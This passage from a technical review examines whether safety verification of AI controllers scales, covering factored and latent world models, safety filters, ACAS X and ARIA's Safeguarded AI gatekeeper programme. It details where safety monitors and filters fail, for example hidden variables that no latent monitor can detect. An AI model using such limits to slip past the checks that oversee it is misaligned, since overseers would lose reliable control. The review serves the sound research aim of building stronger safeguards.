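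Guestrin and colleagues therefore minimize the largest error in any state. If the algorithm converges to a policy, the loss compared with the best policy is at most 2γβ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and β is the largest error that the approximation makes in one step of the backward calculation. For γ = 0.99, the bound is 198β. The algorithm can compute β without listing the states if the terms overlap in a simple enough pattern. But it can compute β only after choosing the terms, and nothing guarantees that β will be small.

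### Random transitions can erase errors

Another reason for optimism is that a random system's past affects it less and less over time. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) considers how to track a system from partial observations by keeping a probability distribution over its current state. In one of the paper's examples, the variables start out independent and have only a few links, but all of them are correlated by the third step. An exact distribution then needs an entry for every joint state.

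Boyen and Koller's method divides the variables into groups. After each step, it keeps the distribution within each group but discards the correlations between groups, which adds an error of at most ε. The next random transition reduces the errors from earlier steps by making the true and approximate distributions more alike.

The mixing rate, also written γ but unrelated to the discount factor, measures how quickly this happens. To find it, take the two starting states whose next-state distributions overlap least. The size of that overlap is γ. A switch that flips with probability 0.1 at each step has γ = 0.2, because both starting positions give each outcome a probability of at least 0.1. Each step multiplies old errors by at most 1 − γ, so the total error never exceeds

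ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ

For the switch, this is 5ε, however long the system runs.

Interaction between groups weakens the guarantee. If each group depends on at most r groups and influences at most q, counting itself in both cases, the guaranteed rate falls to (γ/r)^q. In a line of groups, r and q are both 3, so with γ = 0.2 the rate is about 0.0003 and the error limit is about 3,400ε.

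The actual error can be much smaller than the guaranteed limit. In a ten-variable model of freeway traffic, Boyen and Koller split the variables into two weakly linked groups of five. The guaranteed rate was only 4 × 10⁻⁸, which limits the error to 25 million times ε. The measured error averaged 0.0006, and tracking was 15 times as fast as the exact calculation. The error depended heavily on the choice of groups, rising to an average of 0.13 when they formed three groups without regard to the links.

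These errors are relative entropies, which are averages, under the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the approximate one. A value of 0.0006 still allows the probability of an event to be wrong by up to 0.017, which is too much if the acceptable probability of failure is 0.001. The bound is also an average over the observations the tracker might receive. Boyen and Koller warn that the error may be quite large after a very unlikely sequence of observations, which is often when a safety monitor is most needed. Their result is good evidence that ignoring weak correlations does little harm on average, but it does not provide a sound bound on rare failures.

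Many physical systems also mix slowly from one step to the next. In the heated-room example, rooms at 17.5 °C and 22 °C have almost no chance of reaching the same temperature ten minutes later, so γ is practically zero, even though a room's starting temperature has little effect after a day. Treating many steps as one would raise γ, but each room would then depend on many more of the others.

### Collisions, shared supplies and common causes

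Some environments have strong links between distant parts. With 20 vehicles in a car park, any of the 190 pairs could collide, so a fixed list of dependencies has to connect every vehicle to every other. At any moment, though, only nearby vehicles affect each other. Guestrin and colleagues call this context-specific structure and show how to use it in planning. It helps less when vehicles crowd together. A collision can also correlate the noise in the two vehicles' motion, since a random angle of impact pushes one left and the other right.

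A shared resource connects parts that don't otherwise interact. If 20 machines draw on one power supply, each machine's chance of failure depends on the total load. The verifier can add the total load as an extra variable, so that each machine depends only on itself and the total. But the total depends on and influences every machine, which makes q large.

If failures share a cause, assuming they are independent can make an estimated probability wrong by many orders of magnitude. Suppose each of the 20 machines fails in a given step with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, the probability that all 20 fail together is 10⁻⁴⁰. If half of each machine's risk comes from a power cut that stops all of them, that probability rises to about 0.005, while the probability that at least one machine fails drops from 0.18 to 0.10. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the risk for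 a system that needs every machine, and dangerously underestimates it for one that relies on backups.

An agent can link parts of an environment that would otherwise be separate. In Guestrin and colleagues' computer network, an administrator can reboot only one machine per step. For any fixed choice of machine, the model is sparse. But a sensible administrator looks at the whole network before choosing, so under that policy each machine's next state depends on all the others. A controller that influences many parts of a system can also make Boyen and Koller's mixing guarantee very weak. If it influences 20 groups, each of which depends on four, then with γ = 0.2 the guaranteed mixing rate is about 10⁻²⁶. A capable AI system that acts on many parts of its environment would be such a controller.

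### What to do about correlated noise

Nazeri and colleagues proved that a factored model cannot represent a common cause that acts within a single step, even with wider intervals. Their proof assumes that a product of one-variable distributions matches the true cell probabilities. Summing over all the other variables then shows that each factor is the true distribution of its own variable, so the true cell probabilities must be the product of those distributions.

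The two remedies already described suit different cases. A change of coordinates works, for example, when two variables have correlated Gaussian noise of equal variance, because their sum and difference then have independent noise. A mixture suits a common cause like the power cut, with one component for steps with a cut and one for steps without. But the number of components grows exponentially with the number of separate causes, so ten causes that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations.

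The structure of the model allows two other options. If the cause of the correlation persists, as weather does, the verifier can make it a state variable. The remaining noise is then independent once the weather is known, but the number of cells is multiplied by the number of kinds of weather. Alternatively, the verifier can treat a small group of correlated variables as a single variable and store joint bounds for that group. With 8 cells per axis, a group of three then needs 512 pairs of bounds for each starting cell and action instead of 24, which is feasible if the groups stay small.

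### Evidence from learned world models

The design of a learned world model can guarantee one of the three requirements but not another. DreamerV3 draws its 32 categorical variables independently given its recurrent state, so its noise is independent. But a neural network computes that recurrent state from the whole previous latent state and the action, and nothing in the design makes this dependence sparse.

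Object-centric models are designed to build in more structure. Many use slot attention, in which a small number of vectors called slots compete to represent different parts of an image. Ideally, each slot describes one object, and the model predicts how the slots change. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) cautions that learned slots are not guaranteed to correspond to separate physical objects. *DDP-WM* (2026) gives deformable bodies and granular materials as examples of materials that have no clear division into objects, and instead separates the primary changes in a scene from the secondary ones.

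Dividing a scene into slots doesn't seem to reduce performance in simple tasks. *GOLeWM* (2026) trains one encoder to predict both the whole scene and each slot, then plans with the slot predictions. It had the highest average success rate of the methods compared on four benchmarks. On PushT, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, most of the variation was in slots that tracked moving things. But removing the whole-scene objective sharply reduced success on PushT, so the slots worked well partly because training also used information about the whole scene.

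Neither result shows that the slots are separable in the sense a verifier needs. *GOLeWM* could recover positions accurately by applying a linear formula to all the slots together, which shows that the slots contain the information but not that each slot represents only one object. A planner can also succeed with a predictor that lets every slot influence every other, so high planning success is weak evidence that dependence is sparse, and even weaker evidence that the probability of a collision splits into simple terms.

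A direct test would start with a trained model and a safety requirement, such as avoiding collisions for 100 steps. Researchers could first measure how strongly the slots' next states are correlated given the current state and action, and how much changing one slot can alter the next state of each of the others. They would then approximate the probability of meeting the requirement with functions of at most k slots each, and measure the largest one-step error β over all states, as Guestrin and colleagues do. For a fixed policy, the errors at most add up, so after 100 steps the approximation is within 100β of the model's true probability. This bound guarantees a total error of at most 0.01 if β is at most 0.0001.

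The decisive measurement is how large k must be to achieve this as the number of objects rises from, say, 5 to 50. If three or four slots per function are still enough, factoring and composition have a realistic chance of scaling to large environments. If k has to grow in proportion to the number of objects, the work again grows exponentially with that number.

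## Does a guarantee on a compressed model hold for the full system?

Compression may help even when an environment does not split into separate parts, because an encoder can summarize many interacting variables in a few numbers. But the verifier then proves a guarantee about latent states, and people need it to hold for the full states they represent. Every useful encoder discards information, so many full states share each latent state. If some full states with the same latent state are safe and others are not, no calculation on that latent state can distinguish them.

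Latent safety filters depend on this kind of guarantee. If the latent model predicts that a proposed action would bring the system too close to danger, the filter substitutes a backup action, such as braking. Researchers use these filters for requirements that are hard to express in physical variables, such as not spilling the contents of a container.

### The margin for errors in the latent model

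There are two ways to find the next latent state. One is to let the real system take a step and encode the result. The other is to encode the current state and apply the latent model. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, measure the difference between the two results. The conjugacy error γ is an upper limit on it:

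‖φ(f(x)) − g(φ(x))‖ ≤ γ for every full state x in the region of interest

Here φ is the encoder, f is the real system under its controller, and g is the latent model under the same controller. Neither has any noise. (The letters γ, α and L have new meanings in this section.)

The verifier also needs a barrier function b, which gives each latent state a safety value. Unlike the barrier certificates described earlier, b is positive where the system is safe. On the latent model, b may lose at most a fixed share α of its value in one step:

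b(next latent state) ≥ (1 − α) × b(current latent state)

If b starts above zero, it can approach zero but never cross it. In the real system, the next latent state may differ from the prediction by up to γ. If L is the steepest rate at which b changes, this can lower b by a further Lγ at each step. The value can then fall below zero, but never below −Lγ/α, because from that point the next value is at least

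(1 − α)(−Lγ/α) − Lγ = −Lγ/α

With L = 1, γ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, a safety margin of 0.1 covers the model's errors for an unlimited number of steps.

Lutkus and colleagues tested the continuous-time version, which has the same margin, on two cars. The full system has six variables, two coordinates and a heading for each car. The encoder reduces these to three: the two coordinates of one car relative to the other, and the heading of the controlled car. With an unmodelled disturbance of at most 1, L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the controller has to aim for a distance of 5 to guarantee 4.5. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the cars together, the controlled car reached its target and kept the required distance.

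The example works because the latent state contains everything needed to calculate the distance. The theorem requires that no unsafe state share a latent state with the certified region. If the encoder kept only the controlled car's position and heading, the other car could be anywhere. Every latent state would then correspond to at least one collision, and the theorem would certify nothing, even with γ = 0.

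γ is also hard to find, because the limit has to hold for every full state. In another test, Lutkus and colleagues compressed a model of a pole on a cart from four variables to two and estimated γ numerically on a grid. They note that this does not rigorously verify the system. With thousands of variables, a sound limit on γ would need a different kind of argument, because compression is meant to avoid a grid over the full states.

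### The margin for what the encoder discards

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) adds a second margin for differences in safety between full states that share a latent state. Such a set of full states is called a fiber. The true safety of a full state x is h(x), which is negative if x is unsafe. Each fiber has one reachable state chosen as its reference. The fiber defect D is the largest drop in h, over all fibers, from the reference to any other reachable state on the same fiber.

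The bound takes three steps. Suppose that the barrier never overstates the safety of a reference state. Then for any full state x that the system reaches,

h(x) ≥ h(reference state on the same fiber) − D

h(reference state) ≥ b(latent state)

b(latent state) ≥ −Lγ/α

Together, these give

h(x) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

This is a negative number, so the bound only limits how unsafe the system can become. To guarantee safety, the designer has to build the whole margin into the barrier and check that the controller can still enforce it.

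Suppose an encoder keeps only the average temperature of two rooms, and neither room may exceed 22 °C. Let h be how many degrees the warmer room is below this limit. If the rooms never differ by more than 2 degrees, an average of 20 °C could mean that both are at 20 °C, or that one is at 21 °C and the other at 19 °C. The first state has h = 2 and the second has h = 1, so D = 1. If the margin for model error is 0.2, the controller has to keep the average on the latent model at or below 22 − 1 − 0.2 = 20.8 °C.

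A grid cell is also a fiber, since an abstraction treats every point in it alike. An IMDP needs no separate margin for differences between those points because its intervals already allow for the worst point in each cell. A learned latent model has no such intervals, so the defect needs a separate bound.

### A hidden variable that makes the guarantee fail

The defect can be infinite even when the latent model is perfect. Mootz and colleagues show this with a system of two variables, given here with specific numbers:

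rate of change of x₁ = u

rate of change of x₂ = x₁ + x₂

The encoder keeps x₁ and discards x₂. True safety is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, and the controller always outputs u = 0. Two runs start with x₁ = 0, one with x₂ = 0 and the other with x₂ = 0.01. The state stays constant in the first run, while x₂ grows exponentially in the second.

| Time | Latent state in both runs | Barrier 1 − x₁ in both runs | h in the first run | h in the second run |
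|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.02 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −109 |

The latent model's prediction that x₁ changes at rate u is exact, so γ is zero. The latent states and inputs are identical in the two runs at every moment, so any monitor that receives only those must give the same output for both, even if it stores the entire history. No other barrier function would help, because its value at x₁ = 0 would have to be lower than every value that h takes in the second run, and h falls without limit.

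Methods that rely on measuring a world model's prediction error can't solve this problem, because here there is no such error to measure. For example, *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) estimates the error during use and adjusts the safety filter to compensate. That can help when later observations reveal the model's errors.

The failure depends on three properties of x₂: it never affects the latent state, it grows, and safety keeps falling as it grows. If x₂ had a small effect on x₁, a monitor could work out x₂ from the motion of x₁, though with an effect of 0.01 the monitor would have to multiply the measured motion, and any measurement error, by 100. If the harm from x₂ levelled off, say at 0.5, the designer could subtract 0.5 from the barrier and have a valid guarantee.

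### When the guarantee carries over

A guarantee can also hold if the hidden variable decays over time. The general requirement is detectability, which means that if two states differ in a way that never shows up in the latent state, that difference must shrink over time. Mootz and colleagues need this only for differences that affect safety. For linear systems, they prove that a finite margin exists if safety does not depend on any hidden combination of variables that grows on its own. If safety does depend on one, under mild conditions no continuous barrier function can certify the system. An engineer who knows the equations can check for such a dependence before training a controller. The result assumes that the visible part of the state stays bounded, and it does not cover cases in which hidden differences neither grow nor shrink.

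A guarantee on a compressed model holds for the full nonlinear system if differences in the hidden variables shrink at some minimum rate and the rest of the system has only a limited effect on those variables. A similar condition applies when a verifier uses simulation functions to replace part of a network with a smaller model.

A finite margin can still be too large. In one test, Mootz and colleagues kept x₁ at 0.5 and made the hidden variable x₂ decay at a rate a while x₁ pushed it upwards. The barrier's value was 0.5 throughout, but the lowest true safety value was 0.1 for a = 0.8, zero for a = 0.5 and −0.5 for a = 0.25. x₂ was stable in all three cases, but it could rise higher when it decayed more slowly.

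### Do real encoders discard unstable variables?

An ordinary training objective can produce an encoder like the one in the counterexample. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict its own next latent state instead of reconstructing images. A second part of the objective keeps the latent states spread out, so the encoder cannot map everything to one point. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that an encoder can minimize both parts while discarding every unstable direction of a linear system. It only has to keep and rescale the stable variables, which it can predict perfectly from one another.

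In tests with images of a pole on a cart, a simple feedback controller based on the latent model failed in all ten trials after standard training. It succeeded in all ten when the model was also trained to reconstruct the actions from the first and last latent states of a sequence, an objective that needs no safety labels. But planners that tried many action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even with standard training, so those encoders had kept at least some information about the pole's motion. The proof shows what the objective permits, but training may often produce a better encoder.

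Mootz and colleagues used the same kind of system to compare encoders. The cart had to stay within 2 metres of the centre of its track, and h fell from 1 at the centre to 0 at either end. Their first encoder kept only the pole's angle and rotation speed. Two runs had identical latent histories under this encoder, but the cart crossed one end of the track after 1.8 seconds in one run and the opposite end after 9.0 seconds in the other.

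They then trained 60 small neural encoders to compress the four state variables to two. Half were also trained to make the cart's position easy to recover from the latent state. One of the other 30 let the cart leave the track, so the comparison excludes it.

| Measurement | Plain encoders | Encoders with a safety signal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in recovering the cart's position | 14 cm | 0.6 cm |
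| Estimated model error γ | 0.23 to 2.27 | 0.38 to 3.49 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound is usable if some latent states have a barrier value higher than the combined margin. Since h is never more than 1, a defect of 0.80 takes up most of the range before any model error is added. The suitable encoders could not be identified by their model error, which was slightly higher on average than that of the others, so choosing encoders by prediction accuracy alone could have led to the wrong group.

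The count of 29 out of 30 depends on α, which the designer chooses. With α = 1 instead of 4, the margin for model error is four times as large, and only three of the safety-trained encoders have a usable bound. None of the plain encoders has a usable bound at any of the four values of α tested. But the cart stayed on the track with all 59 encoders in the table, so the difference is in what a verifier could hope to prove, not in how the controllers behaved. Even the usable bounds are estimated from samples, so they are not certificates.

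These conditions also provided two advantages that a world model trained on images lacks. The encoders received the true state as input, and the extra objective used the exact variable that safety depended on.

### How many safe actions must a filter refuse?

Developers usually have records with outcomes labeled safe or unsafe, but no complete list of true states. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) define a measure, the overlap, that needs only such records. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe recorded transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

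Suppose one cell contains 50 safe transitions and no unsafe ones, a second contains 30 safe and one unsafe, and a third contains 20 safe and five unsafe. The second and third cells hold 50 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 50%. To reject every unsafe transition, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both of these cells, along with their 50 safe transitions. It can still accept the first cell, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse while rejecting every recorded unsafe one.

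The test used a simulated ball that had to roll through a U-shaped maze. The system received the ball's position and velocity directly, but a block placed at random in the maze appeared only in the camera images. There were three filter designs. The first put a safety classifier on top of an existing world model's latent state, the second added safety labels to the world model's training, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on the labels. Conformal calibration set each threshold so that the filter should accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

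| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block that the filter accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The separate encoder reduced these to 6% and 1%.

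The size of the latent state does not explain the difference, because the separate encoder used only 20 numbers and the other two used 192. The world model in the first design had been trained to reconstruct actions, as Toso and colleagues recommend. That objective preserves what the robot's actions can change, and no action moves the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the first filter never distinguished the safe scene from the hazardous one, while the separate encoder's filter did so in 86% of pairs.

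The fourth column also shows a limit of calibration. All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but the first filter accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused.

Overlap is better for comparing encoders than for judging one alone, because it depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many latent cells, overlap fell to 84–86% for the first design and 37% for the third. A trained classifier can also separate transitions within a cell, which is why the third filter refused only 16% of safe actions. The results come from one maze and one world model, and the recorded actions were random instead of chosen by a planner.

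### Quantities that the observations never reveal

A second encoder can recover what the first one discarded, but only if the observations contained that information. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied two situations in which they did not. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the system is unsafe now. In a prediction gap, they show a failure once it happens but give too little warning.

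In the first case, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. With only a colour camera, the safety filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time. A third model received only colour images in use but had learned to predict infrared images during training. It also lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. The extra training apparently taught the model that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but did not enable it to measure the wax's temperature from colour images.

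For the second, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. In tests with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill a probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model with a touch sensor made this mistake only once. After calibration, each filter allowed a spill in 14% of 50 trials, but the camera-only filter allowed 18% of harmless movements with an empty bottle, compared with 60% for the filter with touch. Kim and colleagues had to make the camera-only filter less useful to compensate for the missing information. More computing power would not have helped, because the images did not show whether the bottle was full.

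### Evidence from larger world models

Training an encoder on safety helps, and in these experiments it helped more than accurate prediction did. But computing the fiber defect requires the true state and a known safety function. The worst-case calculation must also cover every reachable state on a fiber, which may have thousands of dimensions. For a general world model, nobody has the complete true state, and many safety requirements may not exist as formulas during training.

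Success at a task is a poor substitute for these measurements. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a latent model faithful if it predicts its own next latent state correctly and never gives two different true states the same latent state. A model that met both conditions would have no conjugacy error and no fiber defect for any safety function. They tested DreamerV3 and two other world models on three simple simulated systems. Some models earned high rewards even though their latent predictions were inaccurate after a few steps. The researchers also removed the task-trained parts of one model and planned with its latent dynamics alone. With image inputs, its rewards fell sharply on two of the three systems.

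*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examined a much larger model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, using rendered videos of a ball that disappears from view. In the main test, the model's predictions for the hidden area matched a scene without the ball within 0.3 seconds. A simple classifier could still identify the contents of a closed box from the encoder's features 3.5 seconds later, so the loss occurred in the latent dynamics and would count towards γ, not D. Wang and colleagues describe how such a loss could cause an accident if a robot's model predicts a clear path where an obstacle is hidden and the robot cannot stop in time. Brief extra training on scenes with containers raised the share of correct predictions from 5% to 100%, which suggests that developers can repair a specific gap once they know about it.

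It is harder to tell whether a general model keeps the information needed for requirements it wasn't trained on. Researchers could test this in a large simulator, which records the full state. They would train a world model on the simulator's images and only then choose the safety requirements. Next, they would search for pairs of reachable states that have nearly the same latent history but differ in safety, for example by changing one hidden object at a time. Each pair would give a lower bound on the defect. If they kept finding large defects as they enlarged the latent state and broadened the training, this would be strong evidence against general-purpose compression.

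Even if no such pairs were found, a guarantee would require upper limits on D and γ that hold for every reachable state, and a way to compute them without laying a grid over the full state. A convincing demonstration would compute these limits for simulators with 10, 100 and 1,000 variables, and show that the margins stay small and the computing time grows slowly. The theory also needs to be extended, because Lutkus and colleagues leave conjugacy conditions for probabilities to future work, and Mootz and colleagues leave open the case of recurrent and discrete encoders, such as DreamerV3's.

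Outside a simulator, developers would need independent measurements of the quantities that safety depends on, like those the infrared camera provided for the wax, and they can check an encoder only against the dangers they have thought to measure.

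## How much of the world must the model contain?

A developer who writes a small model from the start doesn't have to compress a large one. Verification on a grid is feasible if a useful safety claim needs only five or six variables, but if it needs thousands, verification depends on structure that a realistic model may not have. Exponential growth in computation therefore prevents verification only if the tasks people care about need models with many variables.

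### Narrow tasks and general agents

One view is that verifying a bounded task requires only a small model built for that task, however large the AI that performs it. A thermostat could run on a neural network with a trillion weights, but it would still affect the two rooms only through their heaters. The verifier needs a model of the rooms, and a filter can block any command that has not been shown to be safe in that model, so the network's size does not increase n.

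The opposing view is that general agents act through language, software and other people, so no short list of variables covers their effects. A heater has a few commands, but a 100-word reply drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, and its effect depends on who reads it. A world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, should cover every future effect relevant to the safety specification. They accept that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed model, because whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world.

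They also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and they argue that if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But an accurate model may still be far too large to verify. An agent only has to predict the results of the plans it considers, and it can correct course when a prediction fails, while a verifier has to bound everything that could happen under the agent's policy.

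### Aircraft collision avoidance with five variables

ACAS X, a collision avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, is a good example of what a small model can do. It tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

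TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, relies on hand-written rules and assumes that pilots respond in a fixed way. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how ACAS X replaces the rules with a table computed from a Markov decision process that assigns a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

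The state has five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until a potential collision and the advisory already in force. The time variable replaces the horizontal positions and speeds. The model needs up to 10 million states, or about 25 values per variable. Computing the table took ten minutes on one processor thread, and the result filled about 300 megabytes. The aircraft's computer estimates the current state from its sensors once a second and looks up the best action in the table.

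A second intruder would add at least three variables. If each took 25 values, the table would grow to 4.7 terabytes, and computing it would take more than 100 days even if the time grew only in proportion to the number of states. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, also advises on turns, so its model must include more of the horizontal geometry. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists seven variables: the time until vertical separation is lost, the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds and the previous advisory.

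The table contains approximate expected costs, not sound bounds, so Kochenderfer and colleagues tested it in simulation. They replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from radar records and generated others from statistical models of the airspace. Compared with TCAS, ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40%. But it issued 38% more advisories when aircraft approached parallel runways, a situation the designers had left out of the model.

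*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) instead bases its formal proofs on formulas for safe regions. It explains that verifying the table directly is infeasible because the table divides the five-dimensional state space into 29 million regions and produces at least half a trillion cases. For an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the weakest compliant response is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that speed. Under the formula, a position is safe if this response and every stronger one avoid the intruder. The proof uses the equations of motion, so it needs no grid.

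Earlier proofs assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder can also manoeuvre, within a fixed limit on its vertical acceleration. They can't remove the limit, because no strategy is certain to avoid an aircraft that is more manoeuvrable than one's own.

The theorem guarantees that an advisory prevents a near collision if following it keeps the aircraft in the safe region. It does not prove that the table always gives such an advisory. It also assumes that the pilot complies, but one pilot at Überlingen did not. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that optimizing the table for one fixed response can also reduce safety when pilots respond differently. The designers later assigned a probability to each of a range of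 response delays.

ACAS X shows that a small model can support a valuable safety system, but the task is unusually narrow. The system has 17 possible outputs, the physics is well understood, and air traffic control resolves most conflicts before ACAS X has to act. Nobody has derived a sound bound on the overall probability of collision from the five-variable model.

### The price of leaving variables out

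A sound guarantee has to allow for the variables that a model omits. Suppose a delivery robot's model contains its position and speed but not the people around it. Within the model, the robot never fails. In reality, someone steps into its path with a probability of at most 0.02 per step, whatever happened before. The model can't predict what follows, so the verifier treats each such disturbance as a failure and gives the failure state an interval of [0, 0.02]. Robust value iteration assumes the upper end at every step:

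guaranteed safety over 100 steps = 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The true probability of safety could be much higher, about 0.998 if only one disturbance in a thousand leads to a collision. Almost all of the loss comes from what the model leaves out, so a finer grid would help very little.

The guarantee also requires the 0.02 limit to hold at every step, regardless of what happened before. If 0.02 is only the average frequency of disturbances, and the disturbances may depend on one another in unknown ways, the verifier has to add up the probabilities. Over 100 steps they sum to 2, so the guaranteed probability of safety is zero.

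Adding the missing variables can require far more computation. Suppose the 0.02 comes from ten omitted variables, each of which causes a disturbance with probability at most 0.002 per step. Modelling nine of them would raise the guarantee only to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82. Modelling all ten, with 8 values each, would remove the loss but multiply the number of cells by about a billion.

A backup controller can reduce how much of the world the model must contain. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis for a research programme on verified AI, describes a design that checks, before each action, that a backup controller would still very likely be able to bring the system to safety. If the robot's backup is an emergency stop that provably works after at least 95% of disturbances, the loss per step falls from 0.02 to 0.001, and the guarantee over 100 steps rises to 0.90. The proof has to cover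 every state that a disturbance could produce, but it doesn't require predicting the disturbance. Cleaveland and colleagues similarly bound the intruder's acceleration instead of modelling its pilot's intentions.

### From hand-written models to learned ones

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of the table shows how each approach affects the state dimension.

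| Level | World model | Number of variables |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | No model to verify against |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | Often thousands, as in DreamerV3 |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Those of each model, plus uncertainty about which model is right |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | As many as the experts can check |
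| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | Possibly few, but the proof must account for the physical detail they omit |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | None for the world, but few requirements qualify |

Experts can audit a large model if its parts repeat. A thousand identical rooms in a ring need only one equation, so Level 3 limits the number of different rules more than the number of variables. At Level 4, Dalrymple and colleagues expect immense computational complexity. They suggest building the models in layers, the way physicists approximate a fluid as molecules and a molecule as atoms.

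One system can combine several levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker model of how it interacts with people. Modelling people as a set of possible behaviours requires no variables for moods and intentions, but it can make the guarantee very hard to meet. If the set allows a warehouse worker to step in front of a robot at any time, the verifier can certify only a robot that is always able to stop.

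Hand-written models have worked for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars in known or controlled environments. When the model has to be learned, its dimension is much harder to control because nobody chose the variables one by one.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple's thesis set out the original plan for Safeguarded AI, a programme that the British research agency ARIA funds. The plan aimed to use the most capable AI models while keeping the world model specific to a task. AI systems would help experts write a model of the relevant parts of the world, and people would audit every change to it. Other AI systems would train a controller and search for a proof that its probability of causing harm stayed below a chosen limit. A small, formally verified program would check the proof, and the controller would run only if the proof passed. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

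ARIA's programme aimed to demonstrate its approach in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years and gave electricity as an example, since balancing Britain's power grid had cost £7 billion in 2022/23. The call for applications, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), asked for problems that scientists already understood and that came in a range of sizes. ARIA wanted the difficulty to come mainly from the number of components, which would make dimension the main obstacle.

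Nine teams received funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project was to use the model checker PRISM to verify AI that manages business processes. Another was to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on a grid with millions of such devices. A third team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

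The specification for a narrow task can cover far more than the task itself. Dalrymple's example is a limit of 10⁻⁴ on the probability that an AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For a power grid, the people harmed could include a patient whose medical equipment fails in a blackout. An engineer could use voltage and frequency limits as a proxy for harm, which would require far fewer variables. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm in normal conditions and stop doing so when a capable system optimizes for it.

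The programme changed before it could test the full plan. ARIA had intended to give a single £18 million grant for the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, but cancelled it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that AI was improving so fast that many of the capabilities would probably arrive without a dedicated team. ARIA redirected the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure.

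In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second round of funding for physical applications and moved the applications work to cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish. By the end of April, Dalrymple had become a technical adviser and handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as a normal result of fixed-term appointments. In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis published in May, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

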